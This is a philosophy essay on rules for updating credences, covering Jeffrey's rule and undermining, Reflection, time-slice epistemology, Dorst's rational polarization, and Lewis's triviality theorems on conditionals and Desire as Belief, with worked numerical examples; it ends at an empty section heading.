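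## Using rules of updating to test accounts of perception and agency

Suppose an eyewitness tells you that a bus was blue, and you then learn that he was asleep at the time. You lose your reason for thinking that the bus was blue, but you gain no reason to think that it was red. Epistemologists call this kind of information an *undermining defeater*. It can also affect beliefs based on your own perception. If a jelly bean looks red and you then learn that the room has a red bulb, you should become less sure that the bean is red. Some philosophers have argued that the standard rules for changing credences don't allow this. If they are right, we have to change either the rules or our account of how experience produces belief.

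### Jeffrey's rule

Conditionalization, like AGM revision, applies when you learn something for certain. A glimpse in poor light may raise your credence that a bean is red from 0.5 to 0.9 without making you certain of anything. Richard Jeffrey's rule is for such cases. It starts from a *partition*, a set of propositions exactly one of which is true, whose credences the experience changes directly. With the partition "red" and "not red", the rule for any other proposition A is

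c_new(A) = c_old(A | red) × c_new(red) + c_old(A | not red) × c_new(not red).

Suppose you think 80% of red beans and 10% of other beans are cherry-flavoured. Before the glimpse, your credence that this bean is cherry-flavoured is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45. Afterwards it is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. If the glimpse had made you certain that the bean was red, the rule would have given 0.8, as conditionalization does.

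The rule assumes *rigidity*, which means that your credences conditional on each member of the partition stay the same. Rigidity is all that the rule adds to the probability axioms. The axioms already guarantee that your new credence in A is the average of your new conditional credences in A, weighted by your new credences in "red" and "not red", and rigidity lets us use the old conditional credences instead. This seems harmless when A is about the bean's flavour, because a glimpse of one bean's colour doesn't change your opinion about how many red beans are cherry.

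### The bean and the bulb

David Christensen raised the difficulty about undermining in 1992, and Jonathan Weisberg turned it into a proof in 2009. Let L be the proposition that the light is red. Before you look, the colour of the light and the colour of the bean have nothing to do with each other, so your credence in L is 0.1 whether or not the bean is red. Then the glimpse raises your credence in "red" to 0.9. By rigidity,

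c_new(L | red) = 0.1 and c_new(L | not red) = 0.1.

So c_new(L) = 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1, and L is still independent of the bean's colour. By Bayes' theorem,

c_new(red | L) = c_new(L | red) × c_new(red) / c_new(L) = 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.1 = 0.9.

If you learn that the light is red and conditionalize, you will still be 0.9 confident that the bean is red. The proof works for any numbers, provided the two propositions start out independent.

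Miller (2016), in *Updating, undermining, and perceptual learning*, notes that the result also rules out the opposite effect. If you learned that you had taken a drug that made your colour vision unusually reliable, you couldn't become more confident that the bean was red. Ordinary conditionalization has the same problem, because a proposition with credence 1 is independent of everything else you might learn.

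Weisberg concluded that these rules conflict with *holism*, the view that how strongly an experience supports a belief depends on your other beliefs. In 2014 he extended the argument to ranking theory and Dempster–Shafer theory.

### What the glimpse changes

The proof is valid, but it assumes that the glimpse directly changes only your credences in "red" and "not red", and that every other change follows from those. In *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, Wagner (2011) rejects this assumption. He argues that rigidity plainly fails for that partition, and that with a suitable partition Jeffrey's rule allows for later defeat.

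Suppose, for example, that every bean looks red in red light. Then you learn nothing about the bean's colour from the glimpse if the light is red, but you can be nearly certain of its colour if the light is ordinary.

| Possibility | Before | After, with rigidity for "red" and "not red" | After, allowing for the light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red bean, red light | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Red bean, ordinary light | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
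| Other bean, red light | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Other bean, ordinary light | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

The last two columns both give "red" a credence of 0.90. If you then learn that the light is red, your credence that the bean is red stays at 0.09/0.10 = 0.90 in the first of these columns, but returns to its starting value of 0.09/0.18 = 0.50 in the second. The second column violates rigidity for "not red", because your credence that the light is red, given that the bean isn't, has risen from 0.1 to 0.9. It should rise, since red light is the most likely explanation of why a bean of another colour would look red.

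According to Miller, Jeffrey thought of rigidity as something to check before using the rule. *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning* likewise objects that Weisberg gives no reason for assuming that the update uses "red" and "not red". Huber's *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm* (2014) defends all three theories that Weisberg attacked. Lange's *Jeffrey Conditionalization Permits Undermining* (2024) also argues that the proof fails to show what Weisberg wanted.

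Jeffrey's rule and undermining do seem to be compatible. But if we apply the rule to the four rows of the table, we have to supply all four new credences ourselves, and the rule only works out the consequences for other matters, such as flavour. Our beliefs about lighting have already influenced the credences we supply. *Jeffrey conditioning, rigidity, and the defeasible red jelly bean* accepts that Weisberg's example fails, but argues that the question of where the inputs come from is now more pressing.

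Miller answers that experience changes several credences at once, and that no rule in the model governs this first change. If an experience makes you 0.7 confident that a ball is red and 0.9 confident that it is spherical, your credence that it is both could be anything from 0.6 to 0.7, so the experience has to set that credence too. This answer suits philosophers who think that seeing a red bean can justify believing that it is red without inference from how it looks. But they have to accept that the model leaves out the step from experience to belief, which they care about most.

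Others think you should conditionalize on "it looks red". Suppose you think that a bean is certain to look red if it is red or the light is, and that otherwise the chance is 1 in 81. Conditionalizing on "it looks red" then gives exactly the last column of the table. We no longer have to supply the four numbers, because they follow from your earlier opinions about beans and lights. But this approach requires experience to make you certain of how things look. Jeffrey introduced his rule to avoid such certainties, and Miller points out that if beliefs about appearances can be undermined too, the same puzzle arises for them.

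In *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence; or Commutativity and Holism*, Gallow proposes a new updating rule for evidence that depends on which background theory is true. Conditionalization is a special case of this rule. Suppose you glimpse a bean that looks red. You learn that it is red if the light is ordinary, but you learn nothing about its colour if the light is red.

An account of perception has to do more than drop rigidity. *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II* (Leitgeb and Pettigrew 2010) starts from the norm that people should minimise the expected inaccuracy of their credences, and shows that Jeffrey's rule violates this norm unless we assume rigidity. The rule it derives without rigidity raises the credence in every possibility in which the bean is red by the same amount, and lowers the credence in each of the others equally until it reaches zero. In our table,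 the four credences become 0.25, 0.65, 0 and 0.10. If you then learned that the light was red, you would become certain that the bean was red too. So an account of perception has to explain why the glimpse changes the relation between bean and light in the right direction, which requires an assumption about how red light affects appearances.

Where rigidity holds, a betting argument supports Jeffrey's rule, since people who depart from it are open to a sure loss. But Trpin (2019), in *Jeffrey Conditionalization*, shows that the rule still calls for caution, because some series of uncertain observations, none of them misleading, will foreseeably lead someone who follows it to become nearly certain of a falsehood.

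### Expecting to change your mind

Rules of updating also have consequences for what people should think about their own future opinions. Suppose Sydney's credence that the landlord is planning to sell the building is 0.3. Sydney thinks that a surveyor is 80% likely to visit this week if the landlord is selling and 40% likely if not. The overall chance of a visit is then 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52. If Sydney conditionalizes, the credence in a sale will be

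- 0.24 / 0.52, or about 0.46, if the surveyor visits
- 0.06 / 0.48 = 0.125, if nobody comes.

Weighting each of these by its chance gives 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.30, which is Sydney's credence now. To prove that this always happens, let E₁ to Eₙ be the things the person might learn, exactly one of which is true. The expected future credence in A is

Σ c(Eᵢ) × c(A | Eᵢ) = Σ c(A and Eᵢ) = c(A).

The first step uses the ratio formula and the second uses additivity. The result implies that you can't expect your opinion to rise on average, but you may still be able to predict which way it will move. You can be 99% sure that it will rise a little, provided that it would fall a long way in the remaining 1% of cases.

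The proof assumes that Sydney will conditionalize, knows this, and will learn exactly one item from a known list. In 1984 Bas van Fraassen proposed a related principle, *Reflection*, as a requirement on everyone:

c(A | my credence in A at a later time will be x) = x.

For Sydney, Reflection follows from the plan to conditionalize. A future credence of 0.46 in a sale would mean that the surveyor had come, and 0.46 is already Sydney's credence in a sale given a visit. Van Fraassen instead based the principle on the view that people have to stand behind their future judgements much as they stand behind their promises.

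Reflection has well-known counterexamples. In William Talbott's, he knows that he had spaghetti for dinner tonight. In a year he will have forgotten, and his credence that he had spaghetti on this date will match how often he eats it, say 0.1. Reflection implies that his credence now, given that it will be 0.1 in a year, should also be 0.1, although he has just eaten the spaghetti. In Christensen's example, someone takes a drug that will make them confident that they can fly. It would be absurd for them to think that they will probably be able to fly, given that they will feel sure of it.

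Neither case is a counterexample to the theorem, because neither person will conditionalize. But both cases refute Reflection as a requirement on everyone. The usual repair is to defer to your future opinions only when you expect to reach them by responding rationally to more evidence. This is plausible, but it treats your future self more as a well-informed source than as someone whose commitments bind you.

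### Reasons for planning to conditionalize

Why should Sydney plan to conditionalize at all? The betting argument is David Lewis's (he also used updating against a theory of desire). Suppose Sydney plans to have a credence of only 0.40 in a sale after a visit, instead of 0.46. A bookmaker who knows the plan can do the following:

1. Sell Sydney a ticket for $46.15 that pays $100 if the landlord is selling, with a full refund if no surveyor comes.
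2. Sell Sydney a second ticket for $3.20 that pays $6.15 if a surveyor comes.
3. If a surveyor does come, buy back the first ticket for $40.

Sydney considers each price fair at the time. If the surveyor comes, Sydney loses $6.15 on the first ticket and wins $6.15 on the second. These cancel, leaving Sydney down the $3.20 paid for the second ticket. If nobody comes, Sydney gets a refund on the first ticket and is again down $3.20. A similar scheme works against any other departure from conditionalization, and Brian Skyrms showed that people who plan to conditionalize are safe from such schemes.

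Hilary Greaves and David Wallace gave an argument from accuracy in 2006. We can again score a credence by its squared distance from the truth. If Sydney plans to have credence x in a sale after a visit, the expected penalty from that part of the plan is

0.24 × (1 − x)² + 0.28 × x²,

because Sydney now gives 0.24 to "visit and sale" and 0.28 to "visit and no sale". The penalty is smallest when x is 0.24/0.52, which is the credence Sydney would have by conditionalizing. It is about 0.129 there and 0.131 at 0.40. Greaves and Wallace proved this for a large class of scores.

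Both arguments are about Sydney's current plan, judged by Sydney's current credences. They leave open what would be wrong with making the plan on Monday and ignoring it on Friday. A bookmaker can't arrange a sure profit without knowing in advance that Sydney will ignore the plan.

### Does rationality bind across time?

Brian Hedden thinks that no requirement of rationality links one time to another. He takes rationality to be "believing and behaving sensibly, given your perspective on the world", where your perspective consists of your present mental states. Sarah Moss calls the general view *time-slice epistemology*. Part of its appeal is that we don't seem to have any special reason to stick to our past opinions. If you had a record of your own credences yesterday and those of two equally competent people, it isn't clear why you should build on yours and ignore theirs. Christensen added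 that a husband and wife with different credences can accept bets that together guarantee the couple a loss. Nobody thinks that this makes either of them irrational, so we need an explanation of why it would be irrational for Sydney to accept bets on Monday and Friday that together guarantee a loss.

Time-slice epistemologists can replace conditionalization with the requirement that your credence in A match its evidential probability, Pr(A | your total evidence now). If Sydney's evidence was K and the visit adds E, Sydney's credence goes from Pr(A | K) to Pr(A | K and E), just as it would by conditionalizing. The two rules therefore give the same credences as long as evidence only accumulates and supports propositions in the ordinary way. In *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, Schwarz (2025) looks for cases where the rules differ, and argues that in them you should keep your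 earlier opinion even though your present evidence no longer supports it.

Suppose a machine makes a perfect copy of your kitchen with you sitting in it, so that afterwards you and the copy have the same experiences and apparent memories. If evidence depends only on these and doesn't favour one location over another, your evidence leaves it open whether you are the original, and your credence that you are should be about 0.5. If you had bought a ticket for $0.90 before the copying that was worth $1 if you once went to school, you would now sell it back for $0.60, a loss of $0.30. Worse, on this view, someone afraid that a lump in their neck was cancer could order 100 copies of themselves with harmless lumps and then become about 99% confident that their own lump was harmless.

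A defender of time-slice epistemology might reply that only you have genuine memories of school, and that genuine memories are evidence. Schwarz answers with a case in which one of three chests contains a treasure. You see inside the red chest on Monday and the green chest on Tuesday. If you see the treasure, that night someone puts you into the state you would have been in if the chest had been empty. Suppose the treasure is in the blue chest. On Wednesday you have two genuine memories of empty chests, so on this view you should be nearly certain that it is in the blue one. If it is in one of the others, you have one genuine memory, so your credence in "blue" should be 1/2. Your credence started at 1/3, so it rises whatever happens, and its expected value is about 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. The theorem about expected credence rules this out for anyone who conditionalizes. Schwarz admits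 that the ideal of retaining what you learn is out of reach here, and recommends staying at 1/3 for each chest. *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality* (Schwarz 2025) studies such fallback rules for people who can't help losing information.

Schwarz's last case involves no loss of evidence. You and Pedro fall asleep, and someone tosses a coin that is 99% likely to land heads. On heads, you go into one of 100 identical rooms, and a machine splits Pedro into 99 copies who fill the rest. On tails, the machine splits you and Pedro stays single. You wake up and see that you aren't Pedro. If you treat yourself as equally likely to be in any of the rooms, the chance of not being a Pedro is 0.01 on heads and 0.99 on tails. Your credence in heads should then be

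(0.99 × 0.01) / (0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99) = 0.5.

Yet you knew beforehand that you would wake up with just this evidence. Schwarz's principle is that expected news is no news, so your credence should stay at 0.99. Conditionalization alone can't give this result, because it handles beliefs about one's own place in the world badly. Under conditionalization, someone who became certain that it was Monday would have to stay certain of it forever. Schwarz and Christopher Meacham have developed a replacement that keeps conditionalization's advantages in betting and accuracy.

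The accuracy argument is weaker here than Schwarz suggests, because you have 99 successors if the coin lands tails. If we average the inaccuracy of your successors within each outcome, the best credence in heads is 0.99. If we add it up instead, the expected total for a credence x in heads is 0.99 × (1 − x)² + 0.01 × 99 × x², which is smallest at 0.5. Schwarz concedes that it is unclear how to count winnings and losses after tails, and it is just as unclear how to count errors. Schwarz's conclusion therefore has to rest mainly on the principle about expected news. In the kitchen case, it also depends on the premise that the copy isn't your successor, which Schwarz grants isn't obvious.

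Schwarz has a better general reply to Hedden. Conditionalization is a norm for how one state should develop into the next, not advice for someone who wakes up and wonders which of several credence functions to adopt, so it doesn't matter whether you can look up your earlier credences. If you see someone put two apples into an empty box and take one out, you should think that one is left, and this seems to depend on keeping what you learned a moment ago. Schwarz also imagines a creature made of one-second segments of different rational people, joined in random order. Each segment would pass Hedden's test, but we wouldn't recognise the result as an agent.

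The stitched creature is a problem for anyone who thinks that beliefs can follow one another in any order. If functionalists are right, a belief affects later beliefs and actions, so a creature needs some continuity to have beliefs at all. But it needs much less continuity than conditionalization requires, and it can have lapses. Timothy Williamson denies that forgetting is irrational. Schwarz replies that forgetting falls short of the ideal, as ignorance of a provable theorem does, although people with limited memories may do well to forget. Someone who doubts that ideal rationality includes knowing every theorem will probably also doubt that it rules out forgetting.

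### Can predictable polarisation be rational?

People can often predict which way their opinions will move. In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen was choosing between Harvard and Oxford for graduate school. Most students at Oxford accepted the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths and most at Harvard rejected it, so he could predict how each choice would affect his opinion. But his choice of school was not evidence about whether the distinction holds. If he expected his credence in it to rise at Oxford, either he violated the theorem's assumptions or he wasn't being rational. Most accounts of political polarisation assume that people whose opinions shift predictably in this way aren't being rational.

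In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst (2023) argues that such shifts can be rational. In one example, Haley knows that someone has tossed a fair coin and will show her a string of letters with gaps. If the coin landed heads, some English word fits the string; if tails, none does. She has seven seconds to look. When there is a word, she finds it half the time.

| What happens | Chance | Credence in heads if she conditionalizes on whether she found a word | Credence in heads on Dorst's model |
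|---|---|---|---|
| No word exists | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| A word exists but she misses it | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| She finds the word | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| Expected credence | | 1/2 | 7/12, or about 0.58 |

In Dorst's model, if Haley misses a word that fits the string, the string still contains subtle hints that there is one. She ought to respond to these hints even though she can't be sure they are there. If she doesn't find a word, she doesn't know whether her credence should be 1/3 or 2/3. Dorst calls evidence *ambiguous* when it is rational to be unsure what credence it supports. Haley's evidence is less ambiguous when the coin lands heads, because she may then find the word. Her credence therefore moves further towards the truth on heads than on tails.

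Dorst's update does well on the tests that supported conditionalization. It is never less accurate than the other update and is sometimes more accurate, and a bookmaker can't exploit it. Dorst proves that if rational people always know which credences are rational for them, then an update passes such tests exactly when it obeys Reflection. Without that assumption, Reflection can fail. Greaves and Wallace's argument doesn't rule out Dorst's update, because they considered only plans that respond to differences a person can detect with certainty. *Polarization is not (standard) Bayesian* likewise argues for giving up the assumption that people always condition on one member of a partition, rather than probabilism.

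*Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* defends the orthodox view that failing to find a word is itself evidence that there isn't one. This view can also allow for hints. Suppose that when Haley finds nothing, she has a feeling that a word fits for two-thirds of the words she misses and for one-sixth of the strings that have no word. Conditionalizing would give her a credence of 2/3 that there is a word if she has the feeling and 1/6 if she doesn't. Her expected credence is then 1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/2, and Reflection holds. Dorst would object that this assumes she can always tell whether she has the feeling. The disagreement is about whether rationality can require people to respond to something they can't identify for certain.

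In *Higher-Order Uncertainty* (2018), Dorst argues that rational uncertainty about what one ought to think is pervasive. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* argues that treating our own reasoning like any other instrument can't make sense of rational uncertainty about what rationality requires. On that approach, Haley's search is a detector that misses half of all words, and finding nothing should lower her credence that there is a word to 1/3. This is attractive when she knows how reliable her search is. It is less clear that it works for judging a complicated argument, where people seldom know how often they miss flaws.

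Dorst also ran an experiment in which a word fitted the string on heads for half of the participants and on tails for the other half. Average confidence in heads ended at 57.7% in the first group and 36.3% in the second. Confidence diverged much less among comparison participants who saw marbles drawn from urns, where the evidence was sometimes weak but not ambiguous. The result supports the claim that searches like Haley's polarise people. It can't show that the participants were rational, since they may simply have lowered their confidence too little when they found nothing.

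An expected rise from 0.50 to 0.58 is too small to explain how someone could confidently predict becoming a committed partisan, so Dorst has Haley do many searches, each on a separate coin. Her average credence in heads rises to about 0.58, so she becomes very confident that more than half of the coins landed heads, and she could have predicted this. But if she fully trusted her final opinion, being 90% sure that she would end up at least 90% confident would require her credence that more than half landed heads to be at least 0.81 now, and it is 0.5. Dorst therefore weakens the test. Haley has to expect each update to make her more accurate about the questions she should care about, and she may forget the strings themselves between searches. Every step passes this weaker test, although at the start she wouldn't trust the opinion she will have at the end.

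If rationality concerns only one moment at a time, it is hard to find a step where Haley goes wrong. Schwarz could say that her mistake is forgetting the strings, since an ideally rational person would remember them. Haley might reply that nobody can remember every string, but she can remember that she expected to end up this confident however the coins landed. Dorst thinks this gives her no reason to lower her confidence, because she cannot tell which of her credences are too high.

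## Drawing conclusions from impossibility theorems

Rules for changing credences can also help us find out what a mental state is. Suppose someone claims that a certain state is just credence in some proposition. Then the strength of the state must stay equal to the credence whenever the person in that state learns something. If we can prove that some piece of evidence would make them unequal, we have to give up either the claim or another premise of the proof. David Lewis gave two proofs of this kind, one about conditional belief and the other about desire.

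### Conditional belief and a die

Someone has rolled a fair die and you haven't seen the result. Your credence that it is a six, given that it is even, is 1/3. We might think that this is simply your credence in the proposition "if it is even, it is a six". Robert Stalnaker proposed the general principle that for every rational credence function c, provided c(A) is above zero,

c(if A, B) = c(B | A).

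If this were true, conditional belief would be ordinary belief in a special kind of proposition. That proposition couldn't be "either it is odd or it is a six", because your credence in that is 2/3. In 1976 Lewis proved that, apart from trivial cases, no other proposition works either. He assumed that the principle still holds after a person learns something and conditionalizes. His proof starts with a proposition A that is compatible both with B and with its negation.

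1. By the axioms and the ratio formula, c(if A, B) = c(if A, B | B) × c(B) + c(if A, B | not B) × c(not B).
2. If you learned B, your credence in "if A, B" would become c(if A, B | B). By the principle, it would also equal your new credence in B given A, which would be 1. So c(if A, B | B) = 1.
3. If you learned that B is false, your new credence in B given A would be 0. So c(if A, B | not B) = 0.
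4. Putting these into line 1, c(if A, B) = 1 × c(B) + 0 × c(not B) = c(B).
5. By the principle again, c(B | A) = c(B).

For the die, line 5 implies that 1/3 equals 1/6. We can see what goes wrong by trying to pick a set of results to serve as the proposition. The set {one, six} has the right credence, 1/3, but if you learned that the result wasn't a six, your credence in that set would be 1/5, while your credence in a six given an even number would be 0. To keep the two equal whatever you learn, the set has to be {six}, which has a credence of only 1/6.

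One can resist the proof by denying that the principle has to hold in every state that evidence could lead to. Fitelson (2019), in *How to model the probabilities of conditionals*, argues that Lewis's proofs rely on an implausibly strong idea of what a rational requirement is, one that Lewis later abandoned in other contexts. Lewis defended his assumption in *Probabilities of Conditionals II* (1986). He thought people should respond to new evidence by conditionalizing, so a state they reach this way from a rational one must be rational too.

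Bas van Fraassen suggested that "if A, B" stands for different propositions depending on the credences of the person who uses it. Lewis objected that people could then hardly disagree about a conditional, because one person would not be denying what the other had asserted.

A common third response is that conditionals are neither true nor false, so the usual laws of probability need not apply to them. Russell and Hawthorne (2015), in *General Dynamic Triviality Theorems*, show that this isn't enough. Line 3 implies that "not B" rules out "if A, B". If so, "if A, B" also rules out "not B", and anyone who learns the conditional has to conclude that B is true. Yet you could learn that if Andrew is at the talk, he is happy, without learning that he is happy. This shorter proof doesn't use additivity or join a conditional to another sentence with "and". To escape it, we have to change the account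 of updating as well, for instance by saying that the order in which a person learns two things can matter. Schwarz defends Lewis's proposal that the number we attach to a conditional is a credence conditional on what the sentence presupposes. That number need not be anyone's credence in a single proposition.

Unless one of these escapes works, confidence in B given A is not confidence in any proposition that stays fixed as evidence comes in. It could still be a relation between two credences, as on the first reading of the ratio formula, or an attitude in its own right.

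### The Humean theory of motivation

Sydney's belief that there was beer in the fridge led to a walk to the kitchen only because Sydney wanted a beer. According to the Humean theory of motivation, people always act in ways that would serve their desires if their beliefs were true, and no belief moves anyone to act by itself. Anti-Humeans think beliefs about what is good are an exception. For example, someone who sincerely believes it would be good to help an old lady across the street may seem to need no further desire to be moved to help.

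Lewis, a Humean, imagined a vote on whom to hire. You would love to have Neiss as a colleague and can't stand Meane, but Meane is slightly better at philosophy. You vote for Meane because you believe that appointing Meane would be good. An anti-Humean could say that your belief overrode your desire. Lewis replied that some desires are warm and others cold, and that you acted on a cold desire to hire the best candidate.

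This reply raises the question of whether the cold desire is anything over and above the belief. In 1988 Lewis formulated a view on which it isn't, and called it *Desire as Belief*. For any proposition A and any rational person,

des(A) = c(A is good).

Here des(A) is the desirability of A for that person, as Richard Jeffrey defined it. If S₁ to Sₙ are possibilities of which exactly one is true, then

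des(A) = Σ c(Sᵢ | A) × des(A and Sᵢ).

The desirability of A is the average desirability of the ways in which A could be true, weighted by how likely each is if A is true. Russell and Hawthorne give the example of two boxes, one of which is yours. Someone tossed a coin and put $100 in the first box if it landed heads and nothing if it landed tails. The second box contains $80. If you care only about money, learning that the first box is yours is worth 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $0 = $50 to you, so learning that the second is yours would be better news.

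Credences lie between 0 and 1, so Desire as Belief applies only if desirability has a scale with the same limits. Lewis also assumed that "A is good" stands for the same proposition whoever is considering it.

### Why the two come apart

Suppose the council is about to decide whether to build a bypass. Sydney doesn't know whether the council will approve it or whether approval would be good, and gives each of the four combinations a credence of 0.25. Then Sydney learns that this council rejects only good plans.

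| Possibility | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, and approval is good | 0.25 | 1/3 |
| Approved, and approval is not good | 0.25 | 1/3 |
| Rejected, though approval would be good | 0.25 | 1/3 |
| Rejected, and approval would not be good | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Total credence that approval is good** | **1/2** | **2/3** |
| **That credence, given approval** | **1/2** | **1/2** |

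Let A be the proposition that the council approves the bypass. Lewis's simplest version of the argument, from 1996, first asks what would happen if Sydney learned A. The desirability of A is an average over the ways A could be true, and the weights in that average already suppose that A is true. Learning A therefore leaves the weights alone. If it also leaves alone the value of each complete way for things to be, the desirability of A does not change. Writing des_A and c_A for Sydney's state after learning A, and applying Desire as Belief both before and after, we get

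c(A is good) = des(A) = des_A(A) = c_A(A is good) = c(A is good | A).

So in every rational state, Sydney's credence that approval is good must equal Sydney's credence that it is good given approval. At first, both are 1/2. But they differ in the rational state Sydney reaches on learning that the council rejects only good plans. This information is equivalent to "A, or A is good", which rules out the fourth row. The credence that approval is good rises to 2/3, but given approval it is still 1/2.

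The desirability of approval depends only on the two rows in which the council approves the plan, and these are still equally likely. Sydney's credence that approval is good also depends on the rows in which the council rejects the plan, so evidence about those rows can change the credence without affecting the desirability.

Russell and Hawthorne bring out how few people could avoid the problem. "A is good" entails "A, or A is good", so by the ratio formula

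c(A is good | A, or A is good) = c(A is good) / c(A, or A is good).

Unless Sydney is certain that approval would be bad, this equals c(A is good) only if the denominator is 1. Sydney would then have to be certain from the start that if approval isn't good, the council will approve the plan. This generalises to the absurd conclusion that whatever isn't good must be true.

Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, add that requiring only rough equality doesn't avoid the result. Suppose Sydney had initially thought that approval was 10% likely to happen, and still 50% likely to be good. Learning about the council would raise Sydney's credence that approval is good to 0.50/0.55, or about 0.91, but the desirability of approval would remain at 0.50.

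### Listing the premises

Lewis thought we should reject Desire as Belief if we have to choose between it and conditionalization. Graham Oddie thought the argument, if sound, would come about as close as any argument could to disproving realism about value. Both treat the theorem as a possible refutation, whereas Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, prefers to see it as an obstacle to stating the anti-Humean view in the terms of decision theory. Anti-Humeans and decision theorists would both gain from such a statement, because each could use the other's arguments, so if the most natural attempt fails, there is reason to look for a better one.

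This suggests a method for any impossibility theorem about the mind. We list the premises, restate each as a claim about the relevant mental states, and ask whether anyone who holds the informal view must accept that claim.

| Premise of the proof | Restated informally |
|---|---|
| des(A) = c(A is good) | You want something exactly as much as you are confident that it is good |
| "A is good" is a single, fixed proposition | What you believe when you believe that something is good doesn't depend on your own attitudes |
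| Desirability follows Jeffrey's formula | To want something is to regard it as good news |
| Learning A doesn't change des(A) | You want something just as much once you know that you have it |
| A rational person could learn "A, or A is good" and nothing else | You can get evidence that links facts to values without revising your other views about value |
| All four rows of the table are possible | Whether A is true and whether it is good are separate questions |

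An anti-Humean who rejects any of these premises can accept the theorem and keep the informal view. The drawbacks of doing so depend on which premise they reject.

### Wanting something and being confident that it is good

The first premise looks false even before anyone learns anything. Stefánsson and Bradley (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, imagine that you are sailing with two friends, Ann and Bob, when both fall overboard. You are almost certain that saving Ann would be good, and equally certain that saving Bob would be. You also think saving both would be about twice as desirable as saving only one. Desire as Belief then requires your credence that saving both would be good to be about twice your credence that saving Ann would be good. But your credence about Ann is already close to 1, and no credence can exceed 1. To meet the requirement, you would have to lower it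 to about 1/2 or less. With six friends in the water, you would have to lower it to about 1/6 or less.

The formula conflates how likely something is to be good with how good it is. Russell and Hawthorne make the same point with a box that very probably holds something barely good, such as a pair of socks, but has a small chance of holding a deadly python. Getting the box is probably good but highly undesirable. Lewis gave a similar argument against a possible fix, which replaces the credence that A is good with A's expected goodness, the average of its possible degrees of goodness weighted by credence. Sydney's case shows why this change isn't enough. If Sydney thinks that approval is good either to degree 1 or to degree 0, its expected goodness is just the credence that it is good, and the table applies as before.

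Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposes a different formula:

des(A) = Σ i × c(the world is good to degree i | A).

Broome's formula uses credences conditional on A, so the rows in which A is false don't affect A's desirability. If we treat the top row of Sydney's table as good to degree 1 and the second as good to degree 0, the desirability of approval is 1/2 both before and after the news. With this formula, saving both friends can also be twice as desirable as saving one.

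Broome thinks Humeans and anti-Humeans should both accept this thesis. They can still disagree about what makes a world good, since Humeans think this ultimately depends on people's desires. This makes the thesis a plausible requirement of rationality, but also a less interesting one for anti-Humeans. As Williams notes, they might want to explain how believing that giving this money to charity is good moves someone to give it. On Broome's account, the desire to give it matches an average of credences about whole worlds, and need not match any one belief about giving the money. The thesis may also be open to challenge, since Nissan-Rozen's *A triviality result for the “Desire by Necessity” thesis* (2015) shows that it can hold together with three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases.

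Price (1989), in *Defending desire-as-belief*, stays closer to Lewis's wording, with des(A) = c(A is good | A). For Sydney this too gives 1/2 before and after. That seems to be the right answer if we are asking how Sydney should feel on hearing that the council has approved the plan. Sydney may think the plan is probably good, but a plan this council has approved is as likely to be bad as good.

Lewis replied that Price's version is "not the right form of anti-Humeanism". Campbell (2017) reconstructs his reasoning in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’*. Lewis's target was an anti-Humean who allows that two equally rational people with the same evidence might want different things. But Lewis argued that Price's formula makes the desirability of A equal to the credence, given A, that something objectively good happens. Two people with the same credences would then have the same desires. Campbell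 points out that Desire as Belief seems to have this consequence too, and suggests that Lewis must have meant "A is good" to stand for different propositions for different people. However, Lewis's 1996 statement of the thesis, which Hájek and Pettit quote, uses the same proposition for all credence functions. On that statement, his objection to Price applies equally to Desire as Belief, the view he set out to refute.

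Ruth Weintraub argued in 2007 that no sensible anti-Humean would accept Lewis's formulation. Daskal agreed in 2010, and offered a more careful formulation that arguments like Lewis's don't affect. Their objection seems right about the exact equality between desire and belief, which few people outside decision theory would accept. But the theorem may still be relevant to anti-Humeans. Even those who think only that you should want A more when you become more confident that A is good have to explain the case of Sydney, whose confidence rises from 1/2 to 2/3 with no change in desirability.

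### Letting "good" depend on the person

Hájek and Pettit accept the equality but reject the assumption that "A is good" always expresses the same proposition. If what it expresses varies with Sydney's credences or desires, then the proposition that had a credence of 1/2 before the news about the council may not be the one Sydney would express with the same words afterwards. The first proposition now has a credence of 2/3, but the second could have a credence of 1/2, matching the desirability of approval. Van Fraassen responded to the proof about conditionals in the same way.

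Lewis had anticipated this move and thought it "too easy". For any desire with a strength between 0 and 1, we can usually find some proposition in which the person has the same credence, but calling that proposition "A is good" doesn't explain anything. Hájek and Pettit reply that several established ethical theories already make the content of "good" or "right" depend on the person, for independent reasons. On the view that G. E. Moore called subjectivism, to say that something is good is to say that one approves of it. Some consequentialists hold that the right act for a person is the one that maximises expected goodness by that person's own credences, so the right act can change when those credences do.

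This view has the drawback that Lewis pointed out for conditionals. If Sydney says that the bypass would be good and a neighbour says that it wouldn't, each is reporting their own attitude, and both reports can be true. Hájek and Pettit reply that people generally assume that their minds work alike, so a difference in attitude is a sign that one of them has missed something, which gives them a reason to argue. But this makes their disagreement much less direct than it seems.

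Hájek and Pettit also concede that their reply may be consistent with the spirit of Hume's view. They suggest that Hume wanted to separate desires from beliefs about a world independent of those desires. My belief that I approve of the bypass is not of that kind. So the reply helps an anti-Humean who would accept any necessary link between belief and desire, but not one who thinks that discovering an objective fact about value can move us.

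### What desirability measures

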